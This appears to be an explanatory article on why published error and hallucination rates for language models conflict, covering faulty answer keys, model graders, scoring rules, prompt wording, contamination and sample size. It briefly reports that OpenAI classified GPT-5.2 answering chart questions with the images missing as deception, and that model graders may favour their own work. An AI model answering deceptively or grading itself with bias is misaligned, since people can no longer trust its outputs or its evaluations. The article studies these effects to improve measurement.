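A language model with web access did the grading. For the GPT-5 report, people independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. OpenAI did not publish a new agreement figure for GPT-5.2.

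The 75% agreement between the grader and people can't be compared directly with an error rate of 0.8%. In the August results, the grader rejected between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims, depending on the model. If people had checked an ordinary sample of those claims and disagreed with the grader on 25%, at least 12% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and people rejected. But the grader found more errors than people did, so the sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims it had rejected. If so, we can't infer much from the 75% about how the grader handles ordinary claims. Still, wrongly rejecting just one correct claim in 200 would account for more than half of the 0.8%.

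OpenAI's more recent reports use a different test, made up of conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test has the same selection problem as translation benchmarks built from failures. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that it should also give any new model a small advantage, because the older model has already failed on this material.

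The flagged conversations also show how a model can become more accurate without producing many more error-free responses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The 23% presumably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, since a model that was already right more than 81% of the time could not become 23% more likely to be right. OpenAI attributes the difference between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If errors were independent, about a quarter more claims would be enough to explain it.

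### Factual errors in different languages

Professional translators working for OpenAI translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge, into 14 languages. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 got 19.2% of the questions wrong in Yoruba and between 8.7% (Spanish) and 12.0% (Swahili) wrong in the other 13 languages. GPT-5's results were almost the same, including 19.4% wrong in Yoruba.

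These error rates are for multiple-choice questions, so they understate how often the model had to guess. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If all of GPT-5.2's wrong answers in Yoruba were unlucky guesses, it would have guessed on about 26% of the questions. The same calculation gives about 12% in Spanish.

A translated test also asks about the same facts in every language. For the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used ECLeKTic, a Google dataset that covers 12 languages. Its facts come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. A model might answer a question correctly in the article's language but fail in another, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model never learned the fact.

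Neither test can predict the share of wrong claims in long answers. A model writing freely in Yoruba could lower its error rate by avoiding subjects it handles poorly, or it could invent details that no multiple-choice question would reveal.

### Do tests reward guessing?

Models often answer when they should say they don't know. In its 2025 post on hallucinations, OpenAI attributes much of this to tests that measure only accuracy. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never worse than the zero for abstaining. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess.

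The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If each one costs k points, the expected score of a guess is

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). AA-Omniscience's net score uses k = 1, so guessing pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the tests cause. Vectara's summaries are a counterexample, because the model is given the facts and still adds unsupported content. Penalties also help only if the model can identify its doubtful answers. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong birthday will give it under any of the penalties above. Developers can also evidently make different choices under the same public benchmarks, since Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer far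 more readily than Claude Fable 5.1.

Instructions can also push a model to guess. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often models answered anyway. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time under lenient instructions, but 89% when the instructions strictly limited the form of the answer, for example to a single whole number. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 34% under both. OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the instructions over abstaining. OpenAI classifies these answers as deception, though many researchers would call them hallucinations.

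Some widely used tests now penalise false answers. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, legal work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, now includes AA-Omniscience. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on that test makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%.

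That formula can penalise guessing too heavily. A model that gets 70% of the questions right and declines the rest earns 7 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating, a total of 12. If it instead guesses on the questions it declined and gets nine in ten of them right, its accuracy rises to 97%, which earns 9.7 points. It earns nothing for not hallucinating, because its hallucination rate is 100% when every question it fails to get right is answered wrongly. Its total on the index falls by 2.3 points, whereas its net score on AA-Omniscience would rise from 70 to 94.

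## How much of a reported error rate is the fault of the test or its grader?

Even under a fair scoring formula, a model can lose points because a question or its answer key is wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers those 50 correctly and errs on 1% of the other 950 makes nine or ten real mistakes, but a grader following the key also rejects the 50 correct answers. The model's reported error rate is about 6%, mostly because of the faulty key.

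More generally, let e be the model's true error rate and f the share of questions with a faulty key. If the model's wrong answers never happen to match a faulty key, the reported rate is

e + f(1 − e).

The second term is the share of questions on which the grader rejects a right answer. When f is 5%, this term makes up 4.95 of the 5.95 percentage points of reported error if e is 1%, but only 3 of 43 if e is 40%.

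Faulty keys therefore distort the results of strong models most, and they also hide progress. If a new model halves the true error rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.9% to 5.95%, and no model can get below 5%.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with short answers, had far more faulty questions than its makers realised. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had fatally ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key or answer-checking program. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the organisation knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

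On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath, after an audit had found "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems (123 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4) and 12 removed ones (five in Tiers 1 to 3 and seven in Tier 4), a total of 147 of the original 350. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that human reviewers had earlier found faults in about one problem in 20, and that an AI-assisted audit found the rest. The hardest problems can take a specialist days to solve, so reviewers can't easily check the answer key by solving them again.

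Earlier repairs corrected faults in both a grader and a question. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the checking program for one Tier 4 problem had rejected right answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. One of the public sample problems contained a mistake in the printed question, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

The table compares error rates before and after the June corrections. The old Tiers 1–3 figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the old Tier 4 figure from gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*. Digital Applied took both new figures from LM Council, a leaderboard that Epoch AI does not run.

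| Problems | Model | Error rate, version 1 | Error rate, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 47.6% | 12.3% |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 27.5% |

Epoch AI confirms that scores rose "across the board", but its announcement doesn't give both the old and new scores for any model. The two columns may also reflect different test settings. Epoch AI gave models the same instructions and the same million-token limit in both versions, but notes that OpenAI used different methods when it tested some earlier models itself.

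The number of corrected problems limits how much of each drop in error rate the corrections can explain. Epoch AI tests models on its private problems, which numbered 290 in the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 285 in the new. GPT-5.5 Pro's scores correspond to 152 solved problems before the corrections and 250 after, an increase of 98. Up to 123 of the private problems were corrected, so the corrections could account for the whole increase.

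On Tier 4, the corrections can only just account for GPT-5.5's higher score. The model solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version. Its new score matches 29 out of 40, although the new version has 41 private problems, so one apparently went unscored. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems, which can add at most 12 solutions and bring the total to exactly 29. The corrections explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, and also failed every problem that Epoch AI removed. The Decoder gives a slightly higher score for the same model, about 75%, which is more than the corrections alone could produce. Different settings or chance probably contributed to the rise. At most 19 of GPT-5.5's 31 failures on the old Tier 4 can have been the fault of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

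Epoch AI also found that the models' ranking stayed much the same, as one would expect if the faults affected every model alike. Suppose 40% of the answer keys are wrong. Models that would score 90%, 80% and 50% with correct keys would then score 54%, 48% and 30%. Correcting the keys raises all three scores, and the strongest model's score the most, but does not change the models' order.

This simple model works well for Tiers 1 to 3. About 57% of those problems needed no correction, so GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 52.4% on the old version implies that it solved about 91% of them, close to the 87.7% it scored on the new version. For GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, the same calculation gives 57%, well below the reported 72.5%, which is another reason to doubt that the corrections alone produced that jump.

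The audit also changes how an earlier result should be interpreted. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs by different models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. GPT-5 then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none. Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, after allowing for 10% with errors. The audit later found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the same as the share that no model had solved. These may not all be the same problems, since some faults don't prevent a model from reaching the expected answer. But a wrong answer key would also make a model fail however often it tried, so many of the problems that looked too hard were probably just faulty.

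Technical failures can also add to an error rate. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, the connection to the model still failed on three of the 48 problems after at least ten retries. Epoch AI counted all three as wrong, which accounts for up to 6 percentage points of the model's 81% error rate.

### Two judges, two rankings

The judge that compares answers with the key can also make mistakes. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined both the questions and the judge of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), for example to restore missing information, and set aside 247 (5.6%) that could not be scored by comparing a final answer with the key.

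One of the problems they set aside asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but the dataset has no figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and the judge marked it wrong because the answer key gives 23. GPT-5 asked for missing information in 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with an image. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong and another marked 27 wrong, even though it was appropriate not to answer.

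Other problems ask for an estimate. In one, GPT-5 estimated that 143,498 numbers below a million have a certain property, when the true count is 130,348. The contest's rules would have given this estimate 18.44 points, but the judge marked it wrong. Another 115 problems ask for a proof, and their answer keys may contain little more than a note that the statement is proven.

Ballon and colleagues then gave five models the remaining 4,181 problems and had two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, score the same answers. Omni-Judge is a small model that the Omni-MATH team trained to score answers, and GPT-5 mini is a newer general model.

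| Model | Error rate, Omni-Judge | Error rate, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.1% | 20.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini does. The judge's mistakes affected models differently, unlike the faults in FrontierMath. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge put Gemini's accuracy 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi's about 4 points higher.

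Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the question or the answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. For instance, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key had 1/2 + √93/6.

The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate on answers where the two judges disagreed, not on all answers. They disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was wrong on roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake.

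GPT-5's two error rates are only one point apart because most of the judges' disagreements cancelled out in the totals, which makes the judges look more consistent than they were. They disagreed on 338 answers, and their totals differed by about 44, so Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

GPT-5 mini's main weakness as a grader was that it followed the answer key even when the key was wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions, and GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong because the key had only four. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but its explanation shows that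 it had not detected the mistake in the key.

### Models as graders of proofs

Grading a proof is harder than comparing two expressions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as graders, 14 of them on 48 solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. To create the solutions, the researchers took correct proofs and added errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7.

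Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement. It penalises large differences much more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

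The models' grading errors did not average out, because several models consistently gave grades that were too high. The next table shows results for four of them when they were given the reference solution and marking scheme. Each model graded every solution 16 times, and its most frequent grade counted as its final grade.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Average excess, out of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
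| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 |

If a set of proofs deserves an average of 3 points out of 7, it should lose 57% of the marks. A grader that scores it 2.15 points too high would record a loss of 26%. This error makes a model look better than it is, the opposite of the effect of a faulty FrontierMath key. A perfect olympiad score from model graders, like the 42 out of 42 that Cline gave GPT-5.6 Sol, is therefore weaker evidence than one from human graders.

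Repeating the grading 16 times helped only a little. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model write a justification for each of the eight possible grades and rate how fair each justification was. The model rated the promising or uncertain justifications most often. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its over-grading to 0.34 points, but it made Qwen3.5-27B about one point too strict.

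These results come from only 48 solutions with deliberately subtle errors, and the graders did not include the strongest models of late 2026. A grader might do better on the cruder mistakes that weak models make.

Model graders may also favor their own solutions. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a second, larger set of flawed proofs, then left that model out of the comparison of graders because earlier research had found that models are biased when checking their own work. The MathArena team had people review its model judges' grades on USAMO 2026 for a similar reason.

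Expert reviewers also have trouble with borderline cases, as they did with some solutions in First Proof's second batch. According to Scientific American, the referees reviewed that batch in two days, although a typical proof takes half a year or more to review.

### Mistranslated questions

Language tests have the same weaknesses. The answer key to a grammar test can omit valid corrections, and translation can change the meaning of a test question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines English benchmarks that the online service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In a Slovenian word problem, feet had become metres, which made the calculation wrong. In a Danish science question, stopping distance had become stopping time. The models tested had solved both problems in English but failed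 them in translation.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the overall effect of translation errors using 651 translated questions from tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. Several language models marked the errors, and eight other models answered the questions. Those eight models' accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on questions with at least one marked error than on the rest, after adjusting for the language, the test, the model, faults in the English original and whether the model had answered the English version correctly.

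GPT-5.2, the most reliable of the annotating models, marked 63% of the translations as containing an error, and accuracy dropped by about 6.8 points on those. That averages to a loss of 4.3 points over the whole test, which is large compared with many differences between languages. For example, GPT-5.2's error rates on OpenAI's translated knowledge test differ by only 3.3 points between Spanish and Swahili. That test probably has fewer translation errors because OpenAI used professional translators, but machine translation alone could create a gap of that size.

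The 4.3 points are an association, and mistranslation may not account for all of them. A convoluted question is harder to translate and to answer, and adjusting for the English result removes only part of that difficulty. The annotation is also uncertain. GPT-5.2's marks matched those of professional translators with an F1 of only 0.55, and each language had only one translator, so agreement between translators could not be measured.

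Thellmann and colleagues estimated what each model would have scored without the translation errors, and the ranking hardly changed. As in FrontierMath, the errors lowered every model's score by a similar amount. A multilingual leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly while overstating how often they all fail.

### Finding the faulty questions

Even reading every question, the most thorough way to find faults, misses some. Ballon and colleagues checked 100 disagreements and found three badly posed problems that had been missed in two complete readings, because the ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. They also found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the readings had not been meant to check.

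Checking cases where judges disagree is an efficient way to find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are. The 14 faulty cases in that sample don't mean that 14% of Omni-MATH is faulty, because a faulty answer key is one cause of disagreement. This method also misses any faulty key that both judges follow.

Another shortcut is to check only the questions that models fail, which is how researchers produced the "platinum" versions of several older benchmarks. This saves a lot of work when models answer most questions correctly, but it can understate the error rate. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The grader wrongly rejects 50 of those answers and wrongly accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so the reported error rate is 13%. Reviewers who check only the 130 failures will restore the 50 right answers and lower the rate to 8%. The true rate is 10%, because the 20 wrong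 answers that the grader accepted were never checked and still count as correct.

The roughly 150 GPT-5 answers that only Omni-Judge accepted show that wrongly accepted answers are not rare. A grader can also accept a wrong answer because the answer key contains the same mistake.

Reviewers can also bias a comparison by checking only the questions that one model fails. They then credit that model for right answers that were marked wrong, but miss the faults that affect only its competitors. When Epoch AI corrected the wording of a Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it re-ran the problem only for models that had scored above 10%. Any weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem got no credit for it, though one problem out of 48 was worth only about 2 percentage points.

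Checking a random sample of the accepted answers removes most of this bias, but it takes more work. In the example above, 20 of the 870 accepted answers are wrong. A reviewer who checked 100 accepted answers at random would expect to find only two or three wrong ones, and would need to check several hundred to estimate the total with any precision.

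## Why do figures from different years and test conditions conflict?

Error rates for the same model can differ even when the questions, answer key and grader are all sound. One study of school algebra found that ChatGPT got between 25% and 47% of problems wrong, depending on the course. When the researchers asked it each of the same questions ten times, the error rates were between 0% and 2%.

### Repeated attempts

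*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested ChatGPT on about 75 textbook problems. Six undergraduates checked the worked solutions and rejected any with a wrong answer or step. The researchers then collected ten replies to each problem and kept the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*.

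| Subject | Problems | Error rate, one reply | Error rate, most common answer of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

One problem is nearly 7% of a 15-problem set, so the 2% rate is presumably an average over the six checkers. They broke ties between answers at random, so they could reach different results from the same replies.

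Voting (taking the most common answer from several replies) helps if a model's mistakes are scattered over many different answers. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* shows an algebra problem that ChatGPT got right in seven of ten replies. A single reply has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the most common answer is right. Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, which probably happened more often in statistics.

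Other rules give still more rates. A measure called pass@k gives credit if at least one of k attempts is right, while pass^k requires all of them to be right. If a model has produced n replies and c are right, then, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains, the chance that k replies drawn from them include at least one right one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance that all k are right is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The next table applies these rules to KQED's example, with n = 10 and c = 7.

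| What counts as success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One reply is right | 30% |
| The most common of the ten answers is right | 0% |
| At least one of two replies is right | 7% |
| Both of two replies are right | 53% |
| All four of four replies are right | 83% |

The lenient rule suits someone who can easily check each attempt, for example with Lean. The strict rule is closer to what a company needs when it runs a model thousands of times and nobody reads the output.

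### Consistency on easy questions

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around the strict rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on every try. The same five models passed an average of 86% of families under this rule, so their error rate rises from 2–4% to about 14%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

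The measure's name (family pass⁴) suggests that a model tries each prompt four times, in which case it needs 16 right answers to pass a family of four prompts. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual share is much higher because the errors cluster in a minority of families.

The choice of rule matters even more for weaker models. Of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main chart, the least consistent passed 18.6% of families under the strict rule and at least 98.5% under the lenient one, so its error rate could be reported as 81% or as less than 2%.

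These rates probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, a milder form of the selection behind *HalloMTBench*. Many of the prompts also test vision more than language. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 include an image, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

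### Wording, tools and reasoning effort

Rewording a question usually changes a model's answers more than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Two replies from the small open model Qwen3-8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time when it was changed.

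Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found a much larger effect by counting the worst case. They had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, an average of about 20 times each, and tested eight open models. When asked for the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 correctly answered 188 mm if the problem was worded politely or was about an artist's studio, but said there was not enough information if the problem was broken into a string of questions.

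Phi-4 got 6.6% of the GSM8K problems wrong in their original wording. If a problem counts as correct only when Phi-4 answers the original and every rewording correctly, the error rate is 61.8%. If one correct answer to any version is enough, it is 0.8%.

Faulty rewordings may account for much of the 61.8%. A second language model checked that each version still had the same answer, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its decisions with human judgement. If 3% of rewordings had lost a necessary fact, about 46% of problems with 20 rewordings would have at least one faulty version. When a different model did the writing, checking and grading, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to 34%.

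The instructions that surround a question usually matter less for modern reasoning models than they did for older ones, at least on tests that are simple to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested the open model gpt-oss with several instructions and randomness settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce. Switching the software that runs a model as an agent had a larger effect, changing scores on a programming benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

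Tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code, can also change a score substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, LLM Reference lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 37.8% without tools and 51.5% with them, quoting DeepSeek's own figures. Those scores correspond to error rates of 62% and 49%. Wording still matters when a model has tools, because the model reads the question before it decides whether to use one. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions that a program could answer, but for many pairs of models they made the gap between the two models depend more on the wording.

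The effect of reasoning effort is less predictable. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports eight comparisons in which researchers varied how much a model could reason. The amount made a significant difference in only one, where GPT-5.4's scores varied by 2.2 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. More reasoning can also lower accuracy, as it did in 21 of 36 runs in HAL, an evaluation of AI agents cited in TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*. These results don't carry over to hard mathematics, where a larger budget let GPT-6 Astra solve three more Erdős problems.

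Most tests reach a model through its API, the connection that other software uses, but most people use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* found higher scores through the API in most comparisons. Published scores can also come from a model's best settings. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, for example, uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning effort levels and hosting companies. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it gives a lower error rate than many users will experience.

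Some settings change the score without changing the quality of the answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a multiple-choice science test whose scoring program read only the first character of each reply. When the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, the replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking for such faults, and for length limits that cut answers off, before attributing a surprising score to the model.

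Developers and independent testers can report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish the instructions they give the model. It has since found that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent ones.

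### Familiar questions

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the test items or close copies of them. This overlap is called contamination, and old public benchmarks are the most exposed to it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect of test problems leaking into training data by commissioning GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems people could solve. A model that had learned the general skill should have scored about the same on both, but some scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. For a model that scored 90% on GSM8K, a drop that large would raise the error rate from 10% to 18%.

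Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to lose more accuracy on unseen problems, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This supports memorisation as a cause, though there may be others. Many models, especially the strongest, lost very little accuracy, and all the models could solve problems they had not seen.

GSM1k tested models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how much contamination raises current models' scores. Thakur and colleagues' 2026 rewordings of GSM8K are more recent, but a model could fail a reworded problem either because it had memorised the original or because the new wording confused it. Models also solved some reworded problems that they had failed in the original wording, which memorising the original can't explain. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Mistral 7B solved 9% in the original wording and 47% in at least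 one version.

Newer benchmarks often try to prevent contamination instead of measuring it. MathArena uses recent contests, and Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private. These measures protect the error rates on the new tests, but they don't show how much contamination has lowered the rates on older ones.

### Small tests

Even with identical settings and fresh questions, a short test leaves a lot to chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of the kind that matters, the 95% margin is roughly

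1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that gets 90% of 30 questions right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 11 percentage points. The next table gives the margin for a 90% score on tests of other lengths.

| Questions | A test of this length | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An olympiad | 24 points |
| 30 | The two AIME papers of one year | 11 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 4 points |
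| 500 | Thakur and colleagues' set for each benchmark | 2.6 points |
| 4,097 | *CIVI*, a test of searching for civic information | 0.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The formula is inaccurate for very short tests and for scores near 100%. With 27 right answers out of 30, it gives an error rate of 10% plus or minus 11 points, a range that includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, a more reliable method, gives about 3% to 26%.

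The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero. A model that can solve only 61% of olympiad problems would solve all six in a contest about one time in 20, so the systems that earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad could still fail a substantial share of similar problems. But the rise from under 40% a year earlier is too large to be luck.

Pardos and Bhandari's single-reply rates are similarly uncertain. The 47% for intermediate algebra comes from seven failures on 15 problems and has a margin of error of 25 points, so there is little reason to think that intermediate algebra was harder for ChatGPT than college algebra. The effect of voting is much more certain because it appears on the same problems in all four subjects.

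Running a test several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. *CIVI* (2026) ran each model three times on the same 410 questions, and a model's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 points on average. The choice of questions can matter as much. On a subset of 150, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3%, a difference of one question. On all 4,097 questions, Claude scored higher, 63.1% to 62.4%.

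### Old results in new articles

Pardos and Bhandari used the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT and ran their experiment with learners between February and May 2023. *PLOS One* published the paper in May 2024, 17 months after that version appeared. KQED then told a general audience that "current AI models are bad at math" and that ChatGPT's answers and methods were wrong a third of the time, without giving the version. By 2026, GPT-5.5 was getting about 3% of much harder contest problems wrong.

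Peer review takes time, and the paper names the version and discusses GPT-4, which was already available. The problem begins when later articles shorten "ChatGPT 3.5, version of 15 December" to "ChatGPT" or "AI". Even a full model name can refer to different models. The ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 before its release and, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, said that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested.

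People also keep citing old scores because they come from a well-known test. A January 2026 article from the University of Sydney gives the early-2025 scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3. These scores imply error rates of 97%, 92% and 52%. The first two were high partly because the exam's makers had rejected any question that leading models could answer at the time.

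Rates from different years can also conflict because the test has changed. Kocmi and colleagues chose harder texts for WMT25, and Vectara replaced its short articles with longer ones in late 2025. A newer model can therefore have a higher published error rate than an older one even if it makes fewer mistakes on the same material.

### Two misquoted translation rates

Analytics Insight's *LLM Translation Hallucination Index 2026* calls Gemini 2.0 Flash a reliable model "for translation tasks", with a hallucination rate of 0.7% as of April 2025. It gives 29.9% for the least reliable model, Falcon 7B. Both models had the same rates on Vectara's old leaderboard, and the article cites Vectara's benchmarks in the next paragraph.

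Vectara's test covers only summaries of short articles, not translation. The published rates are based on 831 documents, so 0.7% is six summaries, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The figure isn't even a rough guide to translation, because a summary can leave out difficult sentences that a translator would have to deal with. By 2026 it was also out of date as a summarisation score, because Vectara had replaced the test.

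The much higher rate comes from Teodoroiu's *Your AI Translation Has a 10-18% Error Rate*. Teodoroiu writes that leading models hallucinate at a rate of 10% to 18% on legal, medical and technical text, and cites data "synthesized" from WMT24 and a report by Intento, a company that evaluates translation systems. The article does not define hallucination, describe a sample or show how the range was derived from the two sources.

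WMT24 could not have supplied such a hallucination rate directly. Much of its human evaluation used ESA, which does not separate hallucinations from other errors. Its smaller set of MQM annotations does record error categories, but someone would still have to decide which ones count as hallucinations and whether to calculate the rate per sentence, paragraph or document. The rate therefore cannot be traced to a measurement that anyone could check.

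The article also calls the range an error rate in its title but a hallucination rate in its text. Teodoroiu later compares the range with a rate of under 2% for "critical translation errors" from internal tests by MachineTranslation.com, a service that runs 22 models and picks the translation most of them agree on. Critical errors are only some of all errors, so the service would have a lower rate in this comparison even if its translations were no better.

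Analytics Insight promotes the same service but reports a much smaller benefit, a reduction of about 18% to 22% in visible errors. Reducing Teodoroiu's range by that much would leave an error rate of about 8% to 15%, not under 2%.

### Questions to ask about a quoted rate

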